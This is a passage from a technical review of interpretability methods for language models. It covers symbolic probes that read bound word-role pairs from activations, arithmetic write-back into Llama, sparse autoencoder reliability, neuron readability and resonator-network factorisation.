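However, the encoder can also cause a blank readout. If it defaults to a code that is almost entirely −1, no word will pass the threshold, whatever the activations contain. The encoder was trained on relatively few arithmetic examples. Bronzini and colleagues enlarged the training set by rearranging the analogies, for example by swapping keys and values, but this added hardly any arithmetic examples, so their share fell from 6% to less than 2%. A fair test would train the encoder on equal numbers of examples of each type and check how often the language model itself gives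 the right answer.

### Concepts in question answering

Bronzini and colleagues also applied the probe to SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Here the code is a plain bundle of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the question, with no bound pairs, so *What was the name of the ship* becomes *name* + *ship*. The probe compares the code directly with the codebook, without unbinding.

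The translation was less accurate than for analogies. For Llama 3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the predicted and correct codes was 0.53, compared with 0.24 for shuffled activations. Bronzini and colleagues then read out concepts before and after the model answered each of 10,000 questions. The concepts became 4.8% less similar to those in the question. The drop was 8.0% when the model answered incorrectly, which they think might reflect a loss of focus on the question.

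One question was what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. The correct answer was solar energy and water, but Llama answered *water and heat*. Before Llama answered, the probe found *try*, *produce*, *hydrogen*, *solar* and *water*. Afterwards, the probe no longer found *try* or *hydrogen*, but it did find *energy*.

The evidence for a loss of focus is weak. The rank correlation between an answer's quality and the share of question-related concepts after the answer was 0.2. A model may also have less need to represent the question once it has written its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Because the code has no roles, it also can't show whether *water* belongs to the question, the passage or the answer.

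### Did the encoder learn the answers?

The encoder's target code contains *peso* even though the word is not in that sentence and the language model may not have computed it. Training rewards the encoder for producing *Mexico* × *peso* when the key is *Mexico* and the relation is currency. The encoder can learn that Mexico's currency is the peso and produce the pair after identifying the key and relation from the activations, even if they contain no trace of *peso*.

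The encoder had many chances to learn such facts during training. Each of the 2,996 words appears in about 150 of the 114,099 analogies on average, and Bronzini and colleagues split the analogies at random into training and test sets, so nearly every word pair would occur in both. The longer test sentences reused the same pairs. The encoder also has at least 55 million parameters, enough to store the codebook's roughly 12 million entries. Changing the wording shows that the encoder can handle activations from a different sentence form, but it doesn't show that the encoder reads the answer from them.

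Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may have memorised some associations. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a key with a value from another relation. An example would be *Australia* with *English* in an analogy about capitals. They treat this small share as reassuring, but it includes only associations that gave the wrong answer. If the encoder had memorised that Mexico's currency is the peso, that answer would count as a success.

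In two control tests on Llama 3.1-8B, the probe did far worse than the 89% it reached in the main experiment. It found the right word 8% of the time when the trained encoder was given shuffled activations, and it succeeded 10% of the time when the task was to extract word pairs unrelated to the sentence. The readout therefore depends on the activations and on the words in the sentence. The tests don't rule out memorisation, because an encoder that had memorised every pair would still need the activations to identify the key and the relation.

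The choice of candidates for unbinding is another weakness. The probe tries several words from the sentence, and combinations of them, and keeps the candidate that best matches the words in the sentence or the correct answer. A researcher who didn't know the answer couldn't use this rule. The rule probably adds only a little to the accuracy, since the control scores were low, though still far above the 0.03% expected from guessing among 2,996 words.

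The selection rule matters more for claims about which concepts a model represents. The probe returned the target pair in 76% of cases and the example pair in 2%. But a perfect code would contain both pairs, such as *Denmark* × *krone* and *Mexico* × *peso*, at equal strength, and unbinding would find both equally well. The difference could come from the selection rule, errors in the encoder or the model itself, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

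### Controls that would settle it

A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would measure memorisation directly. The researcher would keep the sentences but assign each value a random replacement, so that the code for *Mexico* and currency always contained, say, *window*. An encoder could learn these codes only by memorising them. If it did nearly as well as the original encoder, the 83% would be weak evidence that the models had retrieved the answers. Bronzini and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their own controls, but they test an encoder that has already learned the real pairs.

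Another useful test would be to leave some pairs out of training, so that the encoder is trained on *Mexico* and *peso* but never on the two together. Bronzini and colleagues say that the probe cannot extract a concept it has never encountered, but they report no test on new pairings of familiar words. Success would be strong evidence that the activations contain *peso*, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the code for *Mexico* × *peso* doesn't resemble the code for either word or for any other pair. To produce it for the first time, the encoder would have to read both words from the activations and have learned to multiply their codes.

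Comparing the Hyperdimensional Probe with an ordinary probe would show whether the symbolic code helps. A researcher could replace the encoder's output layer with one score for each of the 2,996 words and train this new probe on the same activations to predict *peso* directly. If it were as accurate as the Hyperdimensional Probe, binding and unbinding would add convenience but no accuracy. Bronzini and colleagues decline this comparison because they say probes without VSAs would require a fundamentally different approach. But the comparison would be straightforward, since an ordinary probe could use the same inputs and predict the same words.

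Showing that the language model uses the information would take a causal intervention, such as replacing *peso* with *krone* in the vector. The main encoder works in only one direction, so it can't turn an edited code back into activations.

Bronzini and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with a two-way version, which translated activations into a code for the language of the text and back. They used the resulting vectors to switch the language in which a model continued a sentence. This worked 20% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair of languages. In one example, a French sentence about a place in Utah led to a Spanish one about a village on the Costa del Sol, so the subject changed along with the language. Each code contained a single concept, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model stores or uses bound pairs.

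### Computing with the code

*Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) presents a system that translates a vector into a symbolic code, computes an answer from the code and writes the answer back into the model to influence its output. *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (Dhanraj, 2025) describes the system in detail.

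The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and arithmetic questions about two numbers of up to three digits. For *What is 920 mod 895?*, which asks for the remainder when 920 is divided by 895, the correct HRR code is:

n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 2 + ones ⊛ 0) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 9 + ones ⊛ 5) + type ⊛ modulo

Here n₁ and n₂ are roles for the first and second numbers. The system then works as follows:

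1. A linear encoder translates the last token's vector at layer 17, which has 4,096 numbers, into a code of 2,048 numbers.
2. Unbinding the "type" role shows which operation the question asks for. In this example, "modulo" scored 1.03 and no other operation scored above 0.07.
3. If the best score is below 0.8, the system does nothing and Llama continues as usual.
4. Otherwise, unbinding recovers the digits, and an ordinary Python function computes the answer, 25.
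5. A linear decoder turns the code for the answer into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The system averages this with Llama's own vector, and the remaining layers continue from the result.

Binding is linear when the roles are fixed, so the encoder can compute the whole code as a weighted sum of the activations if the digits and the operation are linearly readable. In the Hyperdimensional Probe, both halves of each pair vary, and a linear encoder generally could not multiply them.

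The results for 2,000 test questions were:

| Task | Llama alone | With the symbolic system |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 53.5% | 98.7% |
| Multiplication, last three digits | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6% | 94.2% |
| Least common multiple, last three digits | 2.5% | 87.3% |
| Remainder of a square | 7.0% | 58.9% |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7% | 91.2% |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7% | 99.4% |
| Bitwise OR | 4.4% | 97.6% |
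| Addition (not in training) | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Whole-number division (not in training) | 95.2% | 97.4% |

On the eight tasks used in training, average accuracy rose from 18% to 90%. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that the system solved 15.4 times as many problems as two alternatives, step-by-step prompting and an efficient form of fine-tuning. This figure is an average of ratios, so it depends mostly on tasks where an alternative scored close to zero. Python does the arithmetic, so the improvement measures how reliably the system can read a question from Llama's activations and write an answer back into them, and doesn't show that Llama became better at reasoning.

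The threshold of 0.8 is meant to prevent harm on other tasks. For example, whole-number division most closely matched "modulo" but scored only 0.57, so the system did not intervene in Llama. None of the non-mathematical questions in a separate test reached the threshold. The small drop in performance on addition suggests that the system still occasionally intervened when it shouldn't have.

### What writing back adds

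The evidence for accurate reading is stronger here than for the Hyperdimensional Probe. The code contains only what the question states, so training doesn't reward the encoder for supplying its own answer. Two numbers and eight operations allow 8 million questions, and the 20,000 training examples cover at most 0.25% of them, so the encoder can't have memorised whole questions. At layer 17, it misread each digit 0.5% to 1.2% of the time. If these errors were independent, it would read all six digits correctly about 96% of the time, close to the accuracy on multiplication.

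Dhanraj concludes that Llama's vectors already keep the two numbers and the operation somewhat separate, since a linear encoder can only recombine information the vectors already contain. This seems right, but it doesn't show that Llama stores the numbers as digits. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so the encoder needs to distinguish only 2,000 cases (1,000 numbers in two positions) in a space of 4,096 dimensions. It could learn a separate direction for each number and map it to the right digits. Leaving some numbers out of the encoder's training would test whether the digits themselves are readable.

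Writing a vector back into Llama shows that the vector affects the model's output, which reading alone cannot establish. The multiplication result would be impossible if the later layers did not use the vector. Writing back also shows that the translation is accurate enough for another program to use.

But it doesn't show that Llama's own vectors have the form of the code. The decoder first learned to reverse the encoder, but Llama's vectors at layer 17 normally represent the question, so inserting an answer there could disrupt the later layers. Dhanraj therefore trained the decoder further on whether Llama produced the right answer. After this training, the decoder may produce any vector that makes Llama output 25, even one that Llama would never form on its own.

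A stricter test would edit the question instead of inserting the answer. The researcher could change 920 to 930 in the code, translate the difference back with the original decoder and check whether Llama answers the new question. This would work best on a task that Llama can do unaided, such as addition. McCoy and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they edited numbers in GPT-OSS.

Success also depended on a fixed question format. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026), in *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, varied the wording of the questions and used less training data. The linear encoder averaged only 53.6% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for a small transformer that read the vectors of many tokens. The linear encoder may have done worse because Llama spreads the question across several tokens, or because the encoder had learned directions specific to one format.

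The transformer encoder performs better than the linear encoder but reveals less about Llama. In the thesis, the linear encoder made the fewest mistakes around layers 17 to 19, after Llama had gathered the question into the last token. The transformer encoder made the fewest around layers 1 and 2, where Llama has barely started processing the text. The vectors there still mostly identify individual tokens, so the encoder, rather than Llama, is probably computing the structure of the question.

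## How does unbinding compare with sparse feature dictionaries?

Unbinding can find only what a researcher has listed in advance, such as the fillers, the roles and the words in a codebook. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from activation vectors, without labels. Each feature has its own direction, and the SAE describes every activation vector as a sum of a few features. This suits ordinary text, where nobody can list every concept beforehand. But a standard dictionary doesn't record when two features share a word or a role.

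### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector h into a list of feature activities z, and a decoder, which uses them to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, usually scaled to length 1. The dictionary normally has more entries than the vector has numbers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with four times as many. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers, so its dictionary had 3,072 entries, of which 64 could be active at once.

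With so many entries, infinitely many combinations can rebuild the same vector, so training needs a rule that favours combinations with few active features. Two rules are common:

- **L1 penalty:** Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ). A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.
- **Top-k:** The SAE keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises only ‖h − ĥ‖².

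Features have no names after training, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what the texts have in common. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* for eight features of Gemma 2 9B that best separated sentences containing "living room" from other sentences. One feature's description was "mentions of living rooms". Another's was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments", so a feature can be useful on a training set by coincidence.

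### Toy models of superposition

Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, *Toy Models* identified superposition as a natural way for networks to represent more features than they have dimensions.

One of the toy networks had to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each was active only about a tenth of the time, it stored all five in directions evenly spaced around a circle.

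Superposition works only if collisions between active features are rare, and the spacing of the directions shows why. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with an inner product of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with an inner product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, its neighbours receive a false signal of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and replacing negative values with zero removes all the false signals. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, each has a readout of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a readout of 0.62. The network would then restore feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3.

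If large networks store features this way, their neurons and the individual numbers in their vectors will mix unrelated concepts. Researchers trained SAEs to undo this mixing.

### Pairs as separate entries

Suppose a network stores sentences such as *cats chase dogs* as sums of bound pairs. *Cats* as subject and *cats* as object contribute different vectors, and an SAE that learned both would list them as two unrelated entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. If a network stores m features by matrix binding, with a different matrix for each position, a good SAE would probably find 2m entries for ordered pairs and 3m for lists of three items.

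The table counts the entries needed for 1,000 words and 10 roles:

| | Dictionary of pairs | Bound code |
|---|---|---|
| Initial list | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 |
| To add a word | 10 more | 1 more |
| To add a role | 1,000 more | 1 more |
| If any role can occur inside any other | 100,000 | 1,010 |

These counts leave out the binding rule, which also takes up space. For activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary of 10,000 pairs contains 41 million numbers. In a linearly transformed TPR with 200 filler dimensions and 10 role dimensions, the matrix W contains 8.2 million. With 1,000 filler dimensions, W would be as large as the dictionary and could act as a lookup table. A bound code is therefore much smaller than a dictionary only if the words share dimensions.

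A dictionary can still show how a sentence is arranged if it has an entry for every pair of word and role. An active entry for *cats* as subject shows that the cats are chasing. But the SAE must learn each entry from examples of that pair. Suppose a word occurs once in a million tokens and fills a certain role 1% of the time. A training set of 500 million tokens would contain the word 500 times but the pair only five times, so an entry for the pair would hardly reduce the loss. A TPR fit could use all 500 occurrences to learn the word's filler vector, although it would need the word's role in each.

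### Autoencoders built from a TPR fit

Zhang and McCoy showed that a TPR fit can supply such a dictionary without any SAE training. For each combination of filler f and role j, they created a feature with these encoder weights w and offset c:

w = (W⁺)ᵀ(uⱼ ⊗ f) and c = −w · b

Here uⱼ is the unbinding vector and W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W. A probe built by unbinding uses the same weights to score one word. The encoder therefore collects the rows of the subject, verb and object probes and applies a ReLU to their scores. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder.

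They compared these constructed SAEs with ordinary top-k SAEs and with supervised SAEs, whose loss also tied features to a list of word-role pairs. Feature quality is the probability that a pair's feature is more active on a sentence that contains the pair than on one that doesn't, so a random feature would score about 50%. The table gives R² first and then quality:

| Model | Top-k | Supervised | Constructed |
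|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 / 72.5% | 0.968 / 100.0% | 0.929 / 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 / 92.6% | 0.987 / 97.3% | 0.968 / 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 / 80.8% | 0.965 / 99.4% | 0.916 / 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 / 94.1% | 0.998 / 99.8% | 0.993 / 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984 / 94.0% | 0.989 / 99.9% | 0.982 / 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 / 97.9% | 0.991 / 99.5% | 0.985 / 99.9% |

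The lower quality of the top-k SAEs is unsurprising because their training did not specify which concepts to find. For example, a feature for all medical jobs in the subject role might be reasonable, but it would not match any single pair on the list.

The R² of the constructed SAEs is weaker evidence for TPRs than it seems. For Qwen3-8B, the TPR fit had an R² of only 0.71, but the SAE built from it reached 0.99. This is probably because the fit must predict the vector from the words alone, while the SAE takes the vector as input and reproduces most of what lies along its features' directions, including anything unrelated to the words.

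The constructed features also need not be sparse. In the earlier example with *cats* as subject and *dogs* as object, the four features would have these activities:

- *cats* as subject: 1.25
- *dogs* as subject: 1.85
- *cats* as object: 1.85
- *dogs* as object: 4.09

All four features are active, although the sentence contains only two of the pairs. Filler vectors with more dimensions usually overlap less, but a ReLU removes only negative scores, so features for absent pairs can still have small positive scores. The quality measure still works because it only compares a feature's activity between sentences.

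Zhang and McCoy chose a fixed sentence format so that they would know which concepts to expect. This let them list all 159 word-role pairs, label every sentence and skip naming features, none of which is possible for ordinary text. The activation vectors of all six models also have more than 159 dimensions, so the SAEs didn't have to separate more features than there were dimensions, which is the problem that SAEs were developed to solve.

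### Do separate training runs agree?

Training an SAE twice on the same data, with different random starting values, gives different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found in 2025 that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features. A feature counts as shared if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some vector in the other dictionary.

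Delisle and Tan found that the most important features recurred less often across runs than features chosen at random. They measured a feature's importance by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set that feature to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

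They traced this to massive activations, which cause most of the variation in these models to lie along a single direction. Suppose that direction is [1, 0] and the SAE has to rebuild [60, 0]. It can do so exactly in many ways, including these:

- one feature, [1, 0], with an activity of 60
- two features, [0.6, 0.8] and [0.6, −0.8], each with an activity of 50

Top-k training does not favor the first solution if both fit within its limit, so each run may settle on a different set of features. The second solution also makes its features look important, because removing [0.6, 0.8] leaves [30, −40], which adds an error of 40 in a direction where the two features had cancelled. Delisle and Tan found that this kind of disruption accounted for 88–100% of the damage from removing important features in the four models they checked.

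An L1 penalty favours the first solution because that solution's activities add up to 60 instead of 100. When such a penalty was added to a top-k SAE on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. Another remedy, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, raised this share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in affected models.

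The same direction inflates the usual measure of reconstruction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A few directions that account for most of the variance could inflate any R², including that of a TPR fit.

Neither remedy makes whole dictionaries reproducible. After the dominant direction was removed, 44–68% of all features recurred, about the same as before. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such differences may be harmless, because if a concept forms a curve, many sets of directions can cover it equally well, and separate runs may find different sets. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by groups of features recur even when the individual features don't. This is reassuring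 for reconstruction, but less helpful to someone who wants to treat each dictionary entry as one of the network's concepts.

TPR fits have some of the same freedom. W can compensate for any invertible change to the filler vectors, so two equally good fits may have different filler vectors. Both fits should still give the same change in the activation vector when one word replaces another in a given role, because the data determine that change. The researcher also knows which filler each vector represents, so there is no need to match vectors between fits.

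### Splitting and merging

The size of a dictionary affects what its entries represent. A small dictionary might have one entry for days of the week, while a larger one might have seven, one for each day. Splitting can also leave gaps in general features. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a failure called absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" stays inactive on certain words, such as *short*, because a more specific feature for the word already includes that information.

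Sparsity can also favour merging features. Suppose *cats* as subject and *chase* as verb have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and both are present with a weight of 1. Two separate features reconstruct their sum with a total activity of 2. A single feature of length 1 for "cats chase", pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same sum with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). The single feature has a lower L1 penalty, and in a top-k SAE it uses one of the k places instead of two. If the two pairs often occur together, an SAE may therefore learn one feature for the combination, even if the network stores the parts separately.

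Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting values. When the SAE's output replaced the original activations, the language model's predictions were only modestly worse with these versions than with trained SAEs. A version that allowed small changes to the random decoder vectors closely matched the trained SAEs and sometimes beat them. An SAE can therefore score well on this test even if training has barely changed its dictionary.

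### Comparisons with simple probes

If SAE features correspond to a model's concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They built each SAE probe by choosing up to 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and training a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the activation vectors directly.

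For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no average improvement with few training examples or unbalanced classes. They had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, since a short list of meaningful features should leave less room for overfitting. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. When they tested the "living room" task on sentences in another language, removing the features that seemed irrelevant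 improved the SAE probe, so misleading features explain part of the problem.

These results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that already has labels. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which is the main reason to use a dictionary. Similarly, a trained linear probe is usually at least as accurate as unbinding at reading any single role.

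Anthropic's interpretability team, which published some of the first large SAE studies, has since moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models and towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). Lindsey attributes the change to urgent needs, such as investigating misbehaviour, and doesn't present it as a verdict on SAEs.

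### Curved features

Each SAE entry is a single direction, but some concepts form curves, such as the circle of weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve:

- **Capture:** The same few entries serve for every point on it.
- **Shattering:** Each entry covers a separate stretch, such as one day of the week.
- **Dilution:** Many overlapping entries cover it, and no small group accounts for the whole.

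They first trained top-k SAEs on artificial vectors made from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features. More active features led to dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. On average, rebuilding a curve took many more dictionary entries than the curve had dimensions, which again indicates dilution. Most of the SAEs represented years with some features for the decade and others for the last digit, each of which was active every tenth year. A dictionary lists such features separately and doesn't show that they describe parts of the same number.

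To recover the curves, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features that tended to be active together or to exclude each other. They used an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that separates direct links between features from indirect ones. The groups included temperatures, colours and political bias. Another group, which nobody had labelled beforehand, covered measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues call this grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

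Another answer is to give each feature several dimensions. The AI company Goodfire does this with a method it calls BSF. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that BSF found a rabbit feature in an image model, with the ears in one part of the feature's space and the face in another.

A TPR can include fillers that lie on a curve, but the researcher has to know in advance which fillers to include, so they would not have found the scientific group this way.

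### How much unmixing do neurons need?

SAEs became popular partly because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata recalls two 2023 studies. In one, raters couldn't form any hypothesis about the median neuron in a small language model. In the other, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the study's most generous measure.

Cammarata, who treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, gives very different estimates for Qwen3-32B. Roughly nine in ten of these halves do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two jobs that are related to each other, and 2–4% are still unexplained. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts have grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".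 Cammarata also reinterprets a famous image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars as detecting a V shape they share (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* also reports criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

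Tigges and colleagues provide more direct measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model that read a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

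Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds *John* in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

If these findings hold, an MLP's output needs little unmixing. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activity, and a researcher can record every activity directly. But the list of neurons may be long. In inneratom-ai's measurements, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons on each token and the largest about 286,000.

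Readable neurons also don't solve the binding problem. A neuron that adds *John* adds the same vector, up to size and sign, whether John is the subject or the object. To store John's role, the network needs different neurons for different roles, or attention heads that transform the vector as they copy it. The vector at a sentence's closing period depends heavily on attention, which copies in already mixed vectors from earlier tokens, so a list of the neurons active at the period would leave out much of what the vector contains.

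### Supervision, coverage, relations and edits

| | Sparse dictionary | Neurons | Unbinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Activation vectors from ordinary text | The model itself | Fillers, roles and inputs labelled with both |
| Names | Added afterwards | Added afterwards | Chosen at the start |
| Evidence on ordinary text | Extensive, with reconstruction errors | Extensive for MLPs | Very limited; most tests use fixed sentence patterns |
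| Who did what to whom | Clear only if pairs have their own entries | Rarely clear from one neuron | Read out role by role |
| New pairing of known parts | Needs a new entry | Unknown | Predictable if the network binds by a general rule |

Dictionaries and neurons can reveal concepts that nobody listed in advance, such as imprecision in scientific writing. Unbinding can't find unlisted concepts, but it can recover how known items are arranged.

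The methods also differ in how they guide edits. With a dictionary, a researcher can change the activity of one feature, but moving *cats* from subject to object means removing the feature for *cats* as subject and adding the one for *cats* as object. The dictionary doesn't show which feature is the second one, or whether there is one. A TPR fit supplies both the vector to subtract and the vector to add, and edits calculated this way usually worked in GPT-OSS.

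Editing a single SAE feature can also mislead. Removing a feature may disrupt a cancellation, as it did in the models with massive activations. Increasing a feature that covers part of a curve may push the vector off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues got smoother results by moving between the average vectors for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday.

Neurons are a practical source of edits because they need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that adding selected neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

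## Can the parts be found when nobody specifies them in advance?

Several methods need less advance knowledge than unbinding but more than a sparse autoencoder. They differ in what the researcher already knows:

| Already known | Still to find | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The codebooks and the binding rule | Which items the vector combines | Resonator network |
| The words in each input | The role of each word | Role-learning network |
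| Only the activation vectors | How the space divides into parts | Neighbour distance minimisation |

### Products of several unknown items

In the MAP scheme, a red circle on the left of a picture could have the code *red* × *circle* × *left*. Multiplying this code by *circle* and *left* gives *red*. Someone who knows none of the three items doesn't know which vectors to multiply by.

Guessing one item at a time doesn't work, because the product isn't similar to any of its factors. Even a combination with two of the three items right scores close to zero. For example, the inner product of *red* × *circle* × *left* with *red* × *circle* × *right* is close to zero because it equals the inner product of *left* with *right*, which are nearly orthogonal.

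With F codebooks of M items each, trying every combination means checking M^F of them. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (Kent, Frady and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four codebooks with 100 items each, which allow 100 million combinations. Storing all the products as 10,000-bit vectors would take about 125 gigabytes.

This search is necessary because the vectors are kept short. In the outer product of one filler and one role, every column is a multiple of the filler and every row is a multiple of the role, so both can be read from the matrix, except for their scale. Elementwise multiplication keeps only the diagonal of that matrix. Many different pairs of vectors have the same diagonal, so the right pair can be identified only by using the codebooks.

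### How a resonator network searches

Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, introduced an algorithm that tests many combinations at once. For a product s of three unknown items, it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for each factor that is the sum of all the items in its codebook.
2. To update one factor, multiply s by the current guesses for the other two.
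3. Compare the result with every item in that factor's codebook. Add up the items, each weighted by its score, and keep only the sign of each entry. This is the new guess.
4. Repeat for all the factors until the guesses stop changing.

If X is the matrix of items for the first factor, and ŷ and ẑ are the guesses for the other two, the update is:

x̂ = sign(X Xᵀ (s × ŷ × ẑ))

With 100 items in each codebook, the product ŷ × ẑ initially contains all 10,000 combinations of the second and third factors. The wrong combinations create a lot of crosstalk, but the right one pushes the result slightly towards the right item. A better guess for one factor then reduces the crosstalk for the others.

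A case with two items per codebook is small enough to work by hand. Each starting guess is the average of the codebook's two items, which is zero wherever they differ.

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| *red* | +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 |
| *blue* | −1 +1 −1 −1 −1 +1 −1 +1 |
| *circle* | +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 |
| *square* | −1 −1 −1 +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 |
| *left* | −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 +1 −1 |
| *right* | −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 −1 |
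| s = *red* × *circle* × *left* | −1 −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 |
| starting guess for colour | 0 0 0 0 −1 +1 −1 +1 |
| starting guess for shape | 0 0 −1 +1 0 0 +1 +1 |
| starting guess for position | −1 +1 0 0 0 −1 0 −1 |

Updating one factor at a time gives:

| Step | Factor | s times the other two guesses | Scores | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 +1 | *red* 1, *blue* 1 | Unchanged |
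| 2 | Shape | 0 0 0 0 0 −1 0 +1 | *circle* 2, *square* 0 | *circle* |
| 3 | Position | 0 0 0 0 −1 −1 +1 −1 | *left* 4, *right* 0 | *left* |
| 4 | Colour | +1 −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 | *red* 8, *blue* 0 | *red* |

In step 1, only the last entry is usable for the colour, and *red* and *blue* have the same value there, so the colour can't be identified yet. The shape has one more usable entry, which is enough to identify it. The shape then determines the position, and the two together give the colour exactly.

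Frady and colleagues also used the algorithm to find an item in a tree. They bound each leaf's vector to the vectors for the turns that lead to it, so unbinding with the leaf's vector returns the product of the turn vectors, such as right, right, left. A resonator network with one factor for each level then recovers the individual turns.

### Capacity and convergence

Kent and colleagues measured the largest number of combinations for which the network identified at least 99% of the factors, allowing at most one iteration per 1,000 combinations. This capacity grew with the square of the vector length for every number of factors they tested, from two to seven. Doubling the length therefore allows four times as many combinations, but if there are three codebooks, each codebook can be only about 1.6 times as large.

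With three factors, the resonator network's capacity was roughly 100 times that of six optimisation methods, which adjust their guesses to reduce an error. In a speed test with vectors of 1,500 entries and three codebooks of 40 items, the resonator network solved every problem, while the optimisation methods in the test solved about 70%.

The optimisation methods fail mainly by settling on wrong answers. For one of them, Kent and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random wrong combination being a stopping point is 1 divided by the number of combinations. The probability is far smaller for a resonator network, about 1/2^(NF) with F factors and N entries per vector.

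A resonator network is not guaranteed to settle, because no known quantity falls at every step. Below capacity, runs almost always settle. As the problem grows, more runs fail to settle, but those that do still give the right answer. The network settles on wrong answers only when the problem is much larger, so until then a user can usually recognize a failed run because it doesn't settle.

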